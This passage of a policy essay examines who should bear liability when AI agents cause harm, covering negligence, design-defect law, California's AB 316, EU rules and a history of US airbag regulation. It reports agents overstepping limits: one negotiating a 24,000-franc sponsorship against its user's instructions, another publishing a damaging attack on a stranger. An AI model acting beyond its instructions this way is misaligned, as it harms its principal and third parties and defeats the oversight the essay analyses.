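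Dickinson adds that large technology companies would help to write the rules, since they have the lobbyists and expertise, and would favour requirements they already meet. Dickinson predicts this from economic theory and past regulation, and does not measure it for agents. Legislators could reduce the burden by exempting small or non-commercial projects, but an exemption broad enough to protect projects like OpenClaw might also have covered the agent that attacked Shambaugh.

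### Who has reason to take care

A duty on platforms could also make deployers careless. Suppose a $100 precaution removes a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss. A deployer who bears the whole loss would buy it, because it reduces their expected loss by $500. If the law made the platform pay 90% of the loss, the precaution would reduce the deployer's expected loss by only $50, so the deployer would skip it. This differs from the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that protected drivers take more risks, because it depends on who pays for the loss and can happen even if nobody feels safer.

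The calculation applies to rules that make the platform pay for accidents, not to a rule that requires a sandbox but leaves the deployer liable. A platform that pays nothing for accidents also has little financial reason to spend $100 on a better design. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes terms that leave the provider responsible only for serious bugs and make the user responsible for safe use. The law would have to divide responsibility to give both parties a reason to take care. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the business using the AI should remain primarily responsible, and that others in the supply chain should answer in proportion to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

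### Lessons from driverless cars and elevators

Free-market writers also argue from the history of cars. In R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer recall two 2017 bills that would have set national rules for driverless cars and overridden some state ones. Safety campaigners, unions and trial lawyers opposed the bills, and both failed. More than 278,000 people died in American road accidents from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer argue that some people died because safer cars arrived late, though they do not blame all of those deaths on the bills' opponents. Nobody can identify the people safer cars would have saved, so politicians tend to overlook them when they weigh a precaution.

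Delay can lead to deaths, but Frazier and Thierer do not estimate how many lives the bills would have saved. Self-driving cars were also less developed in 2017 than they are today, and in 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Frazier and Thierer accept that some safety rules worked, such as those for seat belts, safety bumpers and back-up cameras. Driverless cars are an odd example for anyone who wants to leave safety to users, because a driverless car is itself a passive safeguard built in by the manufacturer. The essay's case against obstructing safe products is stronger than its case against safety requirements.

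Instead of new rules, Dickinson favors general law that judges have developed over centuries, under which makers are liable for defects and users for careless use. This law can cover new machines without mentioning them. In 1983 a Georgia court applied libel law to a telephone directory that had printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear", without needing a special law on printing errors. By the same reasoning, a deployer who carelessly lets an agent publish a false and damaging claim could be liable for it.

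Dickinson uses elevators to warn against writing detailed laws for a new machine. Courts handled early elevator accidents through ordinary duties of care, but legislatures added specific rules anyway. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed attendants, though only in cities of more than 50,000 people. These rules look foolish now, but the laws of the period also covered brakes and the strength of ropes, and Dickinson does not compare accidents with and without such laws. The examples show that legislatures can write bad rules, which is a reason to write them carefully and perhaps to let them expire.

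### Accepting a risk for strangers

The people who received the unwanted emails in Voroshilov's simulation had no part in setting up the agent. A deployer who accepts a risk often accepts it on behalf of people like them, and the arguments from freedom and local knowledge do not justify that. OpenClaw's trust model does not justify it either.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. The experts rated AI users and the general public as most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, rather than users, the most responsibility for addressing them. These are opinions about 24 broad risks, including weapons and unemployment, so they are only weak evidence about who should configure an office agent.

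Defenders of deployer responsibility can reply that liability protects strangers. That is true when the deployer is a hospital or a bank, which victims can find and which has money to lose, but not when the deployer has little money. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of doing $200,000 of damage, and a $300 precaution would prevent it. The average harm is $2,000, so the precaution is worth buying. But a deployer with only $5,000 can lose at most that amount, or $50 on average, so it has no financial reason to spend $300.

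Anonymity has a similar effect on deployers who could afford to pay. If victims could trace only one deployer in ten, a wealthy deployer would pay $200 on average for the same risk, still less than the precaution costs. The matplotlib operator, for example, was anonymous.

Insurance could provide money to compensate victims. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond before certification. If the same rule applied to deployers, victims would have a fund to claim against, and insurers could charge careless deployers more. But someone would have to stop uninsured deployers from operating. Police can use a car's number plate to check whether it is insured, but agents have no equivalent unless a platform or website requires one. For victims who cannot show that anyone was at fault, Dickinson proposes that people insure themselves,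 as they do against medical bills. That would compensate some victims, but it would make people who did not deploy the agents pay for the risk and give deployers no reason to reduce it.

Licences for risky uses have the same strengths and weaknesses as liability. A regulator could require one before an agent handles patient records or moves customers' money, and the applicants would mostly be institutions it already supervises. But it would have trouble even finding the hobbyists. Requiring all hobbyists to hold licences would also restrict their freedom more than a built-in safeguard would, and would repeat the Minnesota rule that Dickinson ridicules.

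Some opponents of new rules are also wary of liability. Frazier and Thierer write that "overregulation and excessive lawsuits" killed flying cars and cheap nuclear power. Someone who wants fewer design rules and fewer lawsuits needs another way to protect strangers, and Frazier and Thierer's essay does not offer one.

Liability, insurance and licences may be enough when the deployer is identifiable and solvent. When the deployer is anonymous, all three depend on someone else linking the agent to a person. A platform could do that, but a user of open-source software could remove the link. The websites where agents hold accounts would be harder to avoid. GitHub, for example, could refuse any agent without a verified deployer. But verification would not help someone harmed by the agent of a deployer with no money and no insurance. Only a safeguard that stops the agent before it acts would protect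 that person effectively, and a deployer with nothing to lose has little reason to install one.

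## The case for liability in place of design rules, and where the law stands

A third position would let victims claim against the platform as well as the deployer, because the platform can often pay for the harm an agent does when the deployer cannot. It would set no rules for how either of them builds or runs an agent, leaving the choice of safeguards to whoever has to pay for the harm.

Suppose a hypothetical platform's agents cause $10 million of harm a year. Requiring approval for every outgoing message would prevent $9 million of it but drive away business worth $12 million. Requiring approval only when an agent promises money would prevent $7 million and cost $1 million. A platform that paid for all the harm would choose the narrower check, because its total cost would be $4 million a year, compared with $13 million for the wider check and $10 million with no check. A legislature could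 write the same rule only if it knew these figures, and it would have to rewrite the rule when they changed.

The example assumes that every victim recovers the full loss. In practice, victims have to fit their loss into a claim that courts recognise.

### What a court would ask

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The person suing has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested deciding what care is reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Skipping the precaution is careless if B < P × L. If one overnight negotiation in 2,000 ended in an unauthorised promise of $20,000, the expected loss would be $10 per negotiation. A one-minute approval step costs most people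 less than that, so a platform that left it out would look careless.

A design defect claim concerns the product more than the maker's conduct. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or reduced the harm. The alternative has to be practical. A car that cannot exceed ten miles an hour would be safer than an ordinary car, but it is not a reasonable alternative to one. Similarly, an agent that asks permission before every step may not be a reasonable alternative to one that works alone.

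Makers also have to allow for foreseeable misuse, such as someone standing on a chair to change a light bulb. A platform can predict that deployers will write vague instructions, approve requests without reading them and hand over passwords that give access to more than the task needs. The platform would have a better defence if a deployer had rewritten its code to remove a check.

What counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Defendants describe the exact, improbable chain of events, while victims describe the general risk. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) argues that American courts should use broad categories when they decide whether a developer owed a duty, and should treat injury from an agent's malfunction, misalignment or misuse as foreseeable. Developers chose designs that perform well but are hard to predict, Abungu reasons, so they should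 not escape liability by pointing to the unpredictability. Developers also decide whether to release a model and how much it can do unsupervised, so Abungu's argument still has some force even if, as they might reply, nobody knows how to build an equally capable model that is easy to predict. The proposal covers only personal injury, though, and agents that work through email and payment accounts more often cause other kinds of harm.

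### The Davos sponsorship

The Star's *AI agents* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times*, gives more detail on the Davos case. Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny startup in San Francisco, had asked for a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. His agent ran on Tasklet, a platform made by Shortwave, another San Francisco startup. While he slept, the agent texted people connected with the event and, after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, agreed to the 24,000-franc sponsorship against his instructions. Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

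If the organisers had sued for the full fee, a court would first have had to decide whether the deal bound Heyneman. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as contracts signed by a company's human representatives bind the company. Air Canada lost a case of this kind after its chatbot promised a customer a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. But Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website to answer customers, whereas Heyneman had not presented his agent to anyone as able to make deals. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that contract or agency law would make a business liable when its model malfunctions by accepting a contract. The organisers might therefore have recovered nothing from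 Heyneman.

Yao reaches a similar result by comparing the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor sets the goal, leaves the methods to the contractor, and is generally not liable for harm those methods cause. Heyneman asked for a speaking slot, and the agent chose whom to contact and what to offer. Yao concludes that a general request for access should not authorise a five-figure payment, and that responsibility should shift towards whoever built or supplied an agent that could promise one. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts, a court could divide the loss. If it assigned him a quarter of the fault, he would bear 6,000 francs and Shortwave 18,000. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a victim can sue a human contractor but not a program. Excusing the person who gave the task therefore leaves the victim with nobody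 to sue unless the law makes the platform liable instead.

Shortwave's founder, Andrew Lee, described an alternative design to the *New York Times*, in which a user might let a bot draft any number of emails but stop it from sending one "without checking with you first". This suggests that a safer design was known and feasible, but it would also have prevented the overnight negotiation, which was the point of using an agent. A check that applied only to promises of money would have kept most of the benefit, but the platform would sometimes have failed to recognise such promises in ordinary prose. Foreseeable misuse adds little here, because negotiating unsupervised is close to what people buy such an agent to do.

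Small changes to the facts could alter the outcome:

| Change to the facts | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Tasklet asked for approval before any promise of money, and Heyneman had switched this off | Shortwave's defence improves, because he knowingly accepted more autonomy |
| Heyneman had told the agent to make deals in his name | The organisers have a good claim to the fee, and his own claim against Shortwave weakens |
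| Every message from the agent stated that it could not make binding promises | The organisers can hardly say that they relied on the promise |
| The agent's mistake had physically injured someone | A negligence claim becomes easier, because the duty to avoid causing physical injury is well established |

The main obstacle for anyone suing Shortwave, shown in the last row, is that negligence law protects people from purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. According to Ramakrishnan, an AI developer currently has no duty, in tort or in contract, to guard against a model that wrongly accepts a contract. Product liability offers little more help, since no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Yao's proposal for dividing the loss is reasonable, but an American court would probably not divide it that way today. Ramakrishnan would let courts fill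 the gap by recognising a duty to take care not to release agents whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. That duty would cover an agent that defrauds a customer, but probably not one that makes an unwise deal. For unwise deals, Ramakrishnan says only that a separate duty "perhaps" should exist.

### American law in December 2026

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The governor signed this rule into law as AB 316 on 13 October 2025, as the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell announced in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers any machine-based system that infers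 from its input how to generate outputs, with no exception for volunteers or hobbyists.

Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail", while the law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It does seem narrow, since defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame one another. Shortwave could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody would have predicted the sponsorship or that Heyneman's instructions were careless. AB 316 also creates no new duty, so it does not help victims whose loss is purely financial.

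The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting). In October, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. But legal experts pointed out that the main American law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If Weil is right, relying on lawsuits would also require new legislation.

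Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, sees less of a gap. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he objected to describing agents as actors that "break loose". He said that when companies had described systems as beyond human control, reviews of the records had shown the systems following someone's instructions. This account comes from *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a training company. Reuters took Ferguson to be addressing developers, but Hennis argues that the same logic applies to any deployer who gives an agent its task. Ferguson's remarks are not legally binding. They fit a case in which a firm tells an agent to merge customer records and gives it access to all of them, but not the Davos case, where the agent exceeded its instructions, or the attack on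 Shambaugh if the operator's account is true.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to extend liability, and all of them remain proposals:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.
- A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.
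- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These proposals target developers. Unless the final texts define "developer" broadly, they may not cover platforms that run another company's model, and Shortwave and OpenClaw could both argue that they are such platforms. On 2 December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still identified essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

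Trahan's draft would impose strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer receives only part of the benefit its models bring, so making it pay for all the harm could keep useful models off the market. An agent might earn its developer $30, bring other people benefits worth $100 and cause $40 of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Under strict liability the developer would lose $10 and withdraw the agent, even though society would be $90 better off with it. Under a negligence rule the developer would keep offering the agent, and the victims would bear the $40. This is a good reason for caution about strict liability, but it does little for third parties who are harmed and receive none of the benefit. Strict liability also spares victims from having to show what a careful developer would have done, which they are badly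 placed to do.

### European law in December 2026

The European Union uses design rules and liability together. Its AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hennis notes that a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying it, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. These duties are owed to regulators and take effect in stages, and they do not themselves compensate anyone. An agent that books speaking engagements would not normally count as high-risk.

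The revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so it does not apply to the agents in the Davos and matplotlib cases. It treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers, which settles the question that American state courts have left open. Victims have to show that the product was defective, not that the manufacturer was careless, but they can claim only for injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use for work. A firm whose agent wrongly merged its customer records could not claim, nor could someone in Heyneman's position. The Directive also does not cover damage to a stranger's reputation.

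The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is closer to what supporters of built-in safeguards want. It requires manufacturers to supply software and connected devices in a secure default configuration, unless they and a business customer agree otherwise for a made-to-order product. As adopted, its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A company that sold an agent platform in Europe with the sandbox switched off might then have to justify that choice. Deployers could still switch the sandbox off, so the rule would not make it mandatory.

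In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google had argued, as many AI companies do, that users can check the answers for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both points and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", as Schneier reports. The reasoning makes sense where a summary harms a third party. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender, and readers' ability to check that claim does little to protect him.

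Even if the ruling survives, it is less clear how far it extends to agents. Google wrote the software, chose the settings and published the results, so it was both platform and deployer. When someone else configures the agent, the platform can argue that the output expresses the deployer's activities. A warning that AI makes mistakes would then be a weak defence against a stranger's claim, but it might still count against a deployer who ignored it.

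### Proving what went wrong

Liability changes behaviour only if victims can win their cases. When an agent causes harm, victims may not be able to show why it happened or whether a safeguard would have prevented it. Even Shambaugh, who investigated his own case in detail, could only estimate how likely each possible explanation was.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that courts can handle uncertainty about what caused a loss, because they already face similar uncertainty in medical malpractice. When a doctor diagnoses a disease late, it may be impossible to know whether the patient would have recovered with earlier treatment. Some courts then award a share of the loss equal to the chance of recovery the patient lost. Similarly, if tests showed that an approval step stops six in ten unauthorised promises, a platform that left it out could owe 60% of the resulting loss.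 This makes the claim workable, but someone has to measure how often people reject unauthorised promises when asked to approve them.

Ramakrishnan would shift some of the burden of proof by letting a jury find a developer careless, without further evidence, if its model behaved in a clearly flawed way. This would help victims most in extreme cases, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, because jurors could recognise the flaw without an expert. It would help less when an agent writes a harsh but partly accurate post. Ramakrishnan also warns that victims may struggle to find independent experts, since many people who understand these systems have worked for the leading companies or depend on them for access.

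Yao's proposal to hold missing logs against whoever controlled them works when the platform hosts the agent. On a standard OpenClaw installation, the deployer controls the computer, but OpenClaw's developers chose the default that wrote logs to a temporary folder, so a court would have to decide which of them was responsible for a missing log. The EU's revised Directive has a more general rule that lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's account is likely to be right.

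None of this helps when the loss is too small to litigate. Heyneman lost €4,000 (about $4,600), and a technical expert could easily cost more. If a thousand users each lost that amount, the harm would total $4.6 million, yet the platform might pay nothing because no single claim was worth bringing. Courts can reduce the problem by letting victims sue as a group, but victims whose agents failed in different conversations may not have enough in common to do so.

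### Missing deployers and volunteer platforms

When the operator is anonymous, how much a victim can collect depends largely on how the law divides a shared loss. A court might find the operator 80% at fault for a $50,000 loss and the platform 20%. If each party owed only its own share, the victim would collect $10,000 from the platform. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect the whole $50,000 from the platform, which could then try to recover $40,000 from the operator. The risk of having to pay the operator's share would give the platform a reason to find out who its customers are and to refuse those who will not identify themselves or carry insurance. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability because it can make a party that was only slightly at fault pay the other parties' shares.

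The rule would do little for a platform that people download and run themselves, because its developers have no list of customers to check. It would also do little if the developers are volunteers without money, because the threat of $50,000 in damages might persuade them to stop publishing the software but would not give them the money to build better safeguards.

Product liability law is also less likely to cover volunteers, because it mostly applies to people who sell or distribute products commercially. Ramakrishnan therefore expects it not to cover many open-source releases. The EU's revised Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and the Cyber Resilience Act has a similar exemption. Negligence could still apply, which is one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for preferring it.

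Liability would cover commercial copies of a volunteer platform better than the free original, because a company that builds a business on the platform is easier to hold responsible. Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. A firm that sold a heavily altered version of OpenClaw could therefore be liable for defects in it. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator in early 2026, but hiring a programmer does not by itself make a company liable for software the programmer published earlier.

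### A reason not to look

Liability can also discourage companies from learning about risks. Reports of its agents' mistakes can help a platform improve its product, but a victim's lawyer can also use them to show that the company knew about the problem. Ramakrishnan argues that this matters more for AI than for most products, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies that build it. A very large claim might also lead a company to take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, because a company that already expects to go bankrupt over one accident has little more to lose from another.

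Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages when a company causes harm that it failed to investigate or disclose. They could also penalise a developer for a catastrophe if it left out a precaution that a comparable company used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. Applied to agents, this second rule would let the most careful platform set the standard for its competitors without a regulator prescribing any design. But it would work only if at least one company adopted the precaution before the law required it.

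Even with these changes, Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence at length against its critics, concludes that lawsuits cannot be the main way to govern the most powerful models, and that developers should also have a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks in advance, with independent checks that they do. This conclusion concerns catastrophic risks more than unwanted sponsorships. When an ordinary agent backed by a solvent company causes a moderate loss to a known victim, liability could achieve much of what a design rule would, once courts or legislatures recognised the loss. The matplotlib case was different because the operator was anonymous, the platform was then a free project a few months old, and the harm was to a stranger's reputation.

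## Whether makers add safeguards without being forced to

If suppliers add good safeguards voluntarily, the law needs neither design rules nor wider liability. The long American dispute over passive restraints is a test of whether they do. Passive restraints are devices, such as airbags and automatic belts, that protect car occupants without their having to do anything. The government proposed a rule requiring them in 1969, then delayed it, repealed it and brought it back, so it is possible to compare what car makers did under the threat of a rule with what they did when the threat receded.

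*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) gives a detailed history of the dispute. Albaum spent eighteen years on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and was an officer of an insurance company, both of which campaigned for airbags. The Institute supported the book, and Albaum disclaims "any pretensions to neutrality or objectivity". But much of the evidence consists of the makers' own letters, testimony and market research, and some of it supports their side.

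### Seat belts before the federal rules

In 1956, Ford built its advertising around safety. It fitted stronger door latches and a redesigned steering column, and offered padded dashboards and seat belts as options. Buyers ordered far more belts than Ford had planned for, but Chevrolet outsold Ford heavily early in the model year, and Ford quietly moved on to other advertising themes. Many people in the industry concluded that "safety does not sell". One company's bad season was weak evidence for this, since buyers may simply have preferred that year's Chevrolet, and some Ford executives believed that sales would have been even worse without the campaign.

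Lap belts became standard equipment in front seats from January 1964, before any federal rule required them, but a state legislature had started the change. After New York passed a law on belts, the major makers announced in 1961 that all their 1962 cars would have anchorages for belts, though not the belts themselves. Mass producers have good reason not to build a different car for each state, so one state's law could change cars across the country.

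When Congress took up car safety in 1966, carmakers first proposed to write voluntary standards under an exemption from antitrust law. Their record weakened their case. Senator Robert Kennedy asked General Motors (GM) how much it had spent on safety research in 1964, a year when it made $1.7 billion in profit. GM first said $1.2 million, then later insisted the figure was $193 million. GM then admitted that it had hired private detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, the lawyer who had attacked its Corvair in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Both houses passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously. The act required the government to set "practicable" standards for how a car must perform and left the method to the makers.

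The agency that enforces the Act, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 in 1967. At first it required only seat belts, which about a fifth of motorists wore. In June 1969 the government proposed adding passive restraints. The date by which the first cars would need them then moved by almost fifteen years:

| Date | Decision | First cars to need passive restraints |
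|---|---|---|
| June 1969 | First proposal | January 1972 |
| May 1970 | Revised proposal | January 1973 |
| November 1970 | First "final" rule | July 1973 |
| March 1971 | Second "final" rule | August 1973 |
| October 1971 | Delay after the White House intervened | August 1975 |
| March 1974 | New proposal | Autumn 1976 |
| December 1976 | Secretary Coleman chooses a demonstration instead | No date |
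| June 1977 | Secretary Adams's rule | September 1981 |
| April 1981 | Delay under President Reagan | September 1982 |
| October 1981 | Repeal | No date |
| July 1984 | Secretary Dole's rule | September 1986, for one car in ten |

### Unready technology

At a public meeting in August 1969, the three largest carmakers supported the idea of airbags but said the technology was not ready. Ford's chief body engineer tried to demonstrate one outside the hall, but nothing happened when he pressed the button. GM described a test in which a dummy the size of a six-year-old rested against the instrument panel, and the inflating bag threw it back with lethal force.

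The following June, GM nevertheless offered its own schedule. It expected to install 150,000 airbag systems in the 1973 model year, to have capacity for a million the next year, and to make airbags standard in all its cars by the 1975 model year. Ford proposed to offer them as an option across its range by January 1975, but only for the front passenger seats.

The makers were right on several points. The early rules required protection in rollovers and in rear seats, for which the industry had no working designs, and NHTSA later relaxed those requirements. The agency had also hoped to do without seat belts, but came to accept that airbags needed at least a lap belt as well. NHTSA dismissed the danger to children in the 1970s, but in the 1990s some children were killed because they were too close to airbags when the bags inflated.

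Airbags that protected people in the front seats in a frontal crash arrived sooner than some makers had suggested. In January 1968 a Ford spokesman said they were probably ten years away, but GM put them on sale in its larger 1974 models, less than six years later. Edward Cole, GM's president and the industry's strongest supporter of airbags, said in July 1974 that experience on the road "satisfies us that it works like it's supposed to". He was relying on only 14 crashes, which he accepted were too few to measure how much protection the bags gave.

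### The White House steps in

In April 1971, Ford executives Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca met President Nixon in the Oval Office. Iacocca complained about the cost of safety rules, especially those for airbags. Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman later testified that the president told him to order Transportation Secretary John Volpe to stop the airbag regulations. Volpe protested, and Nixon overruled him. In October the government postponed the passive-restraint requirement for two years and allowed seat belts with an ignition interlock in the meantime.

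Another Nixon aide, Peter Flanigan, had negotiated the new date with the makers. He told the president that they found it "entirely acceptable" but would say in public that they wanted a later one. Their public statements are therefore weak evidence of what they could manage.

The years after the delay are a rough test of what makers do when the pressure eases. In June 1973 GM suspended its plans for mass production because NHTSA had not settled which crash-test dummy to use. Two months later the agency adopted a dummy that GM had helped to develop. GM, which had once planned for a million airbag cars, then planned for 50,000 in the 1974 model year and 100,000 in the next. It sold about 10,000 over three years, and Ford built 831. Albaum found little sign that makers did any development work on airbags in the first years after the delay. By 1975 five potential suppliers had stopped production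 work, and one of them, Allied Chemical, did not expect to resume on any meaningful scale without a federal mandate.

The delay was probably not the only reason investment dried up. The oil embargo of October 1973 helped cut car sales by 23% the following year, and buyers turned away from the large models in which GM offered airbags. A federal appeals court had also ordered NHTSA to make its crash tests more objective, although it confirmed that the agency could require technology that was not yet fully developed. But Allied's position is hard to explain without the delay, because a supplier that expected carmakers to buy airbags anyway would not have needed to wait for a mandate.

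### What buyers wanted

GM sold only 10,000 airbag cars from 1974 to 1976, although it could have built about 100,000 a year. In GM's own telephone survey of 475 people who had bought large Oldsmobiles, 57% thought airbags would be beneficial if every car had them, so the low sales don't necessarily mean that buyers did not want them. About a third said they would be very interested in buying airbags at $100, but only 1% at $300. GM put the extra cost at $218 and said it was already losing $250 on each system it sold. On those figures, a maker acting alone could not attract many buyers at a price that covered its costs.

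GM also did little to sell airbags. In 1976 Albert Karr of the *Wall Street Journal* tried to buy a car with an airbag and met resistance, and a survey by the newspaper found that many dealers discouraged customers who asked. Cole, by then retired, said that GM had not tried to create a desire for airbags. Another GM president, E.M. Estes, admitted on television in 1979 that the company "didn't really push" them. But consultants whom NHTSA hired to study the episode found no evidence that GM lacked commitment. They blamed uncommitted dealers and worries among buyers that GM's market research had missed.

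The results of surveys of the wider public depended on who ran them. In 1972 Chrysler showed 270 couples several kinds of restraint and a list of advantages and disadvantages, in which most of the disadvantages were those of airbags. 84% of the couples preferred belts and 3% preferred airbags. A year earlier, GM had interviewed 630 recent car buyers in Chicago, and about half preferred airbags, even after hearing the likely prices. GM did not publish that survey at the time. The Insurance Institute later reported that about 80% of people who planned to buy a new car preferred protection that required no action from them.

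William Coleman, the Secretary of Transportation under President Ford, accepted in December 1976 that airbags worked, could be produced at a reasonable cost, and would prevent thousands of deaths a year. He still refused to require them because he believed the public would reject them. Drivers' anger at the interlock had already led Congress to give itself the power to veto any such rule. Coleman negotiated a demonstration instead. GM agreed to have capacity for 300,000 airbag cars and Ford agreed to build 140,000, at prices of $50 for a driver's airbag and $100 for the full front seat. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984), written for a later version of the rule, describes the demonstration's purpose as showing the public that airbags worked.

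The programme was voluntary, but the makers accepted it as the alternative to a mandate. They insisted on a clause that released them if the government proposed a mandate again. Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, proposed one in March 1977, nine weeks after the signing. When Adams issued the rule in June, he asked the makers to build the cars anyway. Henry Ford II refused. GM said it would offer airbags in all its large cars before the rule took effect. But when President Carter left office in January 1981, nobody had put a new airbag car on American roads.

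### Cost, and belts as the better remedy

In 1977, Adams's department estimated that airbags for the whole front seat would add $112 to the price of a car, while GM estimated $193 and Ford $235. In 1984 NHTSA itself put the figure at $320, assuming high production volumes. In 1984 dollars, GM's estimate was about $330 and the department's about $190. The makers had been much closer to NHTSA's later figure, even though Adams was right that their estimates served their interests.

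NHTSA also calculated whether airbags would save owners more than they cost. A full front system would cost $364 over the life of a car, including extra fuel. If one occupant in eight also wore a lap belt, it would save $76 to $158 in insurance premiums, leaving the owner $206 to $288 worse off. This leaves out the value of avoiding death or injury, which is the reason to buy an airbag, but it helps to explain why insurers' discounts alone did not create a market. Allstate had announced a 30% discount on medical and injury cover for airbag cars in 1973.

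The makers' other main argument was that people should wear the belts they already had. From 1970 Ford maintained that a belt, if worn, protected people at least as well as an airbag, and the 1984 estimates support this. By those estimates, a lap and shoulder belt reduces an occupant's risk of death by 40% to 50%, an airbag alone by 20% to 40%, and the two together by 45% to 55%.

The difficulty was getting people to wear seat belts. Carmakers wanted states to require it by law, which had raised belt use to around 75% in parts of Australia. At least twelve states considered such a law in 1972 and twenty in 1974, but none adopted one, and Congress withdrew the money it had offered to states that did. In 1978 the head of NHTSA wrote to every governor about belt laws, and the 27 who had replied by December were all pessimistic. Advertising did no better. After carmakers paid for a campaign in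 Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1977, more people told interviewers that they usually wore belts, but observers from the Insurance Institute counted 13% of drivers wearing them there, compared with 12% in Milwaukee, which had no campaign.

The makers had therefore identified the more effective device, but their way of getting people to use it was not available in the 1970s. They also sometimes claimed more than the evidence supported. In 1977 GM claimed, based on its own engineers' judgements, that airbags with lap belts would protect people no better than seat belts already did at the low rate of use at the time. Adams rejected the claim as lacking objectivity, and even NHTSA's lowest 1984 estimates show large reductions in deaths.

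### The *State Farm* ruling

Adams's rule let makers choose between airbags and automatic belts, which wrap around an occupant when the door closes. Most makers chose belts, which NHTSA priced at $40 a car. In a 1979 study for the agency, observers found 81% of drivers wearing the automatic belts in Volkswagen Rabbits equipped with them, compared with 13% of drivers generally wearing seat belts. But the designs makers planned for most cars had a buckle that let the owner detach the belt and leave it off.

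President Reagan took office in January 1981 promising to deregulate industry, and in October NHTSA repealed the passive-restraint requirement. The agency reasoned that nearly all new cars would have detachable automatic belts, that many owners would detach them, and that the rule might cost about $1 billion without making people much safer. The insurer State Farm was among those who sued.

In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that the repeal was arbitrary. The court held that an agency may change its mind but must give reasons that follow from the evidence, just as it must when it adopts a rule. NHTSA's reason concerned only detachable belts, one of the two devices that satisfied the standard. Even if those belts were useless, the agency had itself found airbags effective. NHTSA had not discussed the obvious alternative of removing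 the belt option and requiring airbags, and all nine justices agreed that this was unlawful.

The court said car makers had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag and lost. They had then chosen a kind of belt that might not achieve the standard's purpose, but the court said their choice was no reason to give up that purpose. Otherwise, a company could escape any performance standard by picking the weakest way of meeting it.

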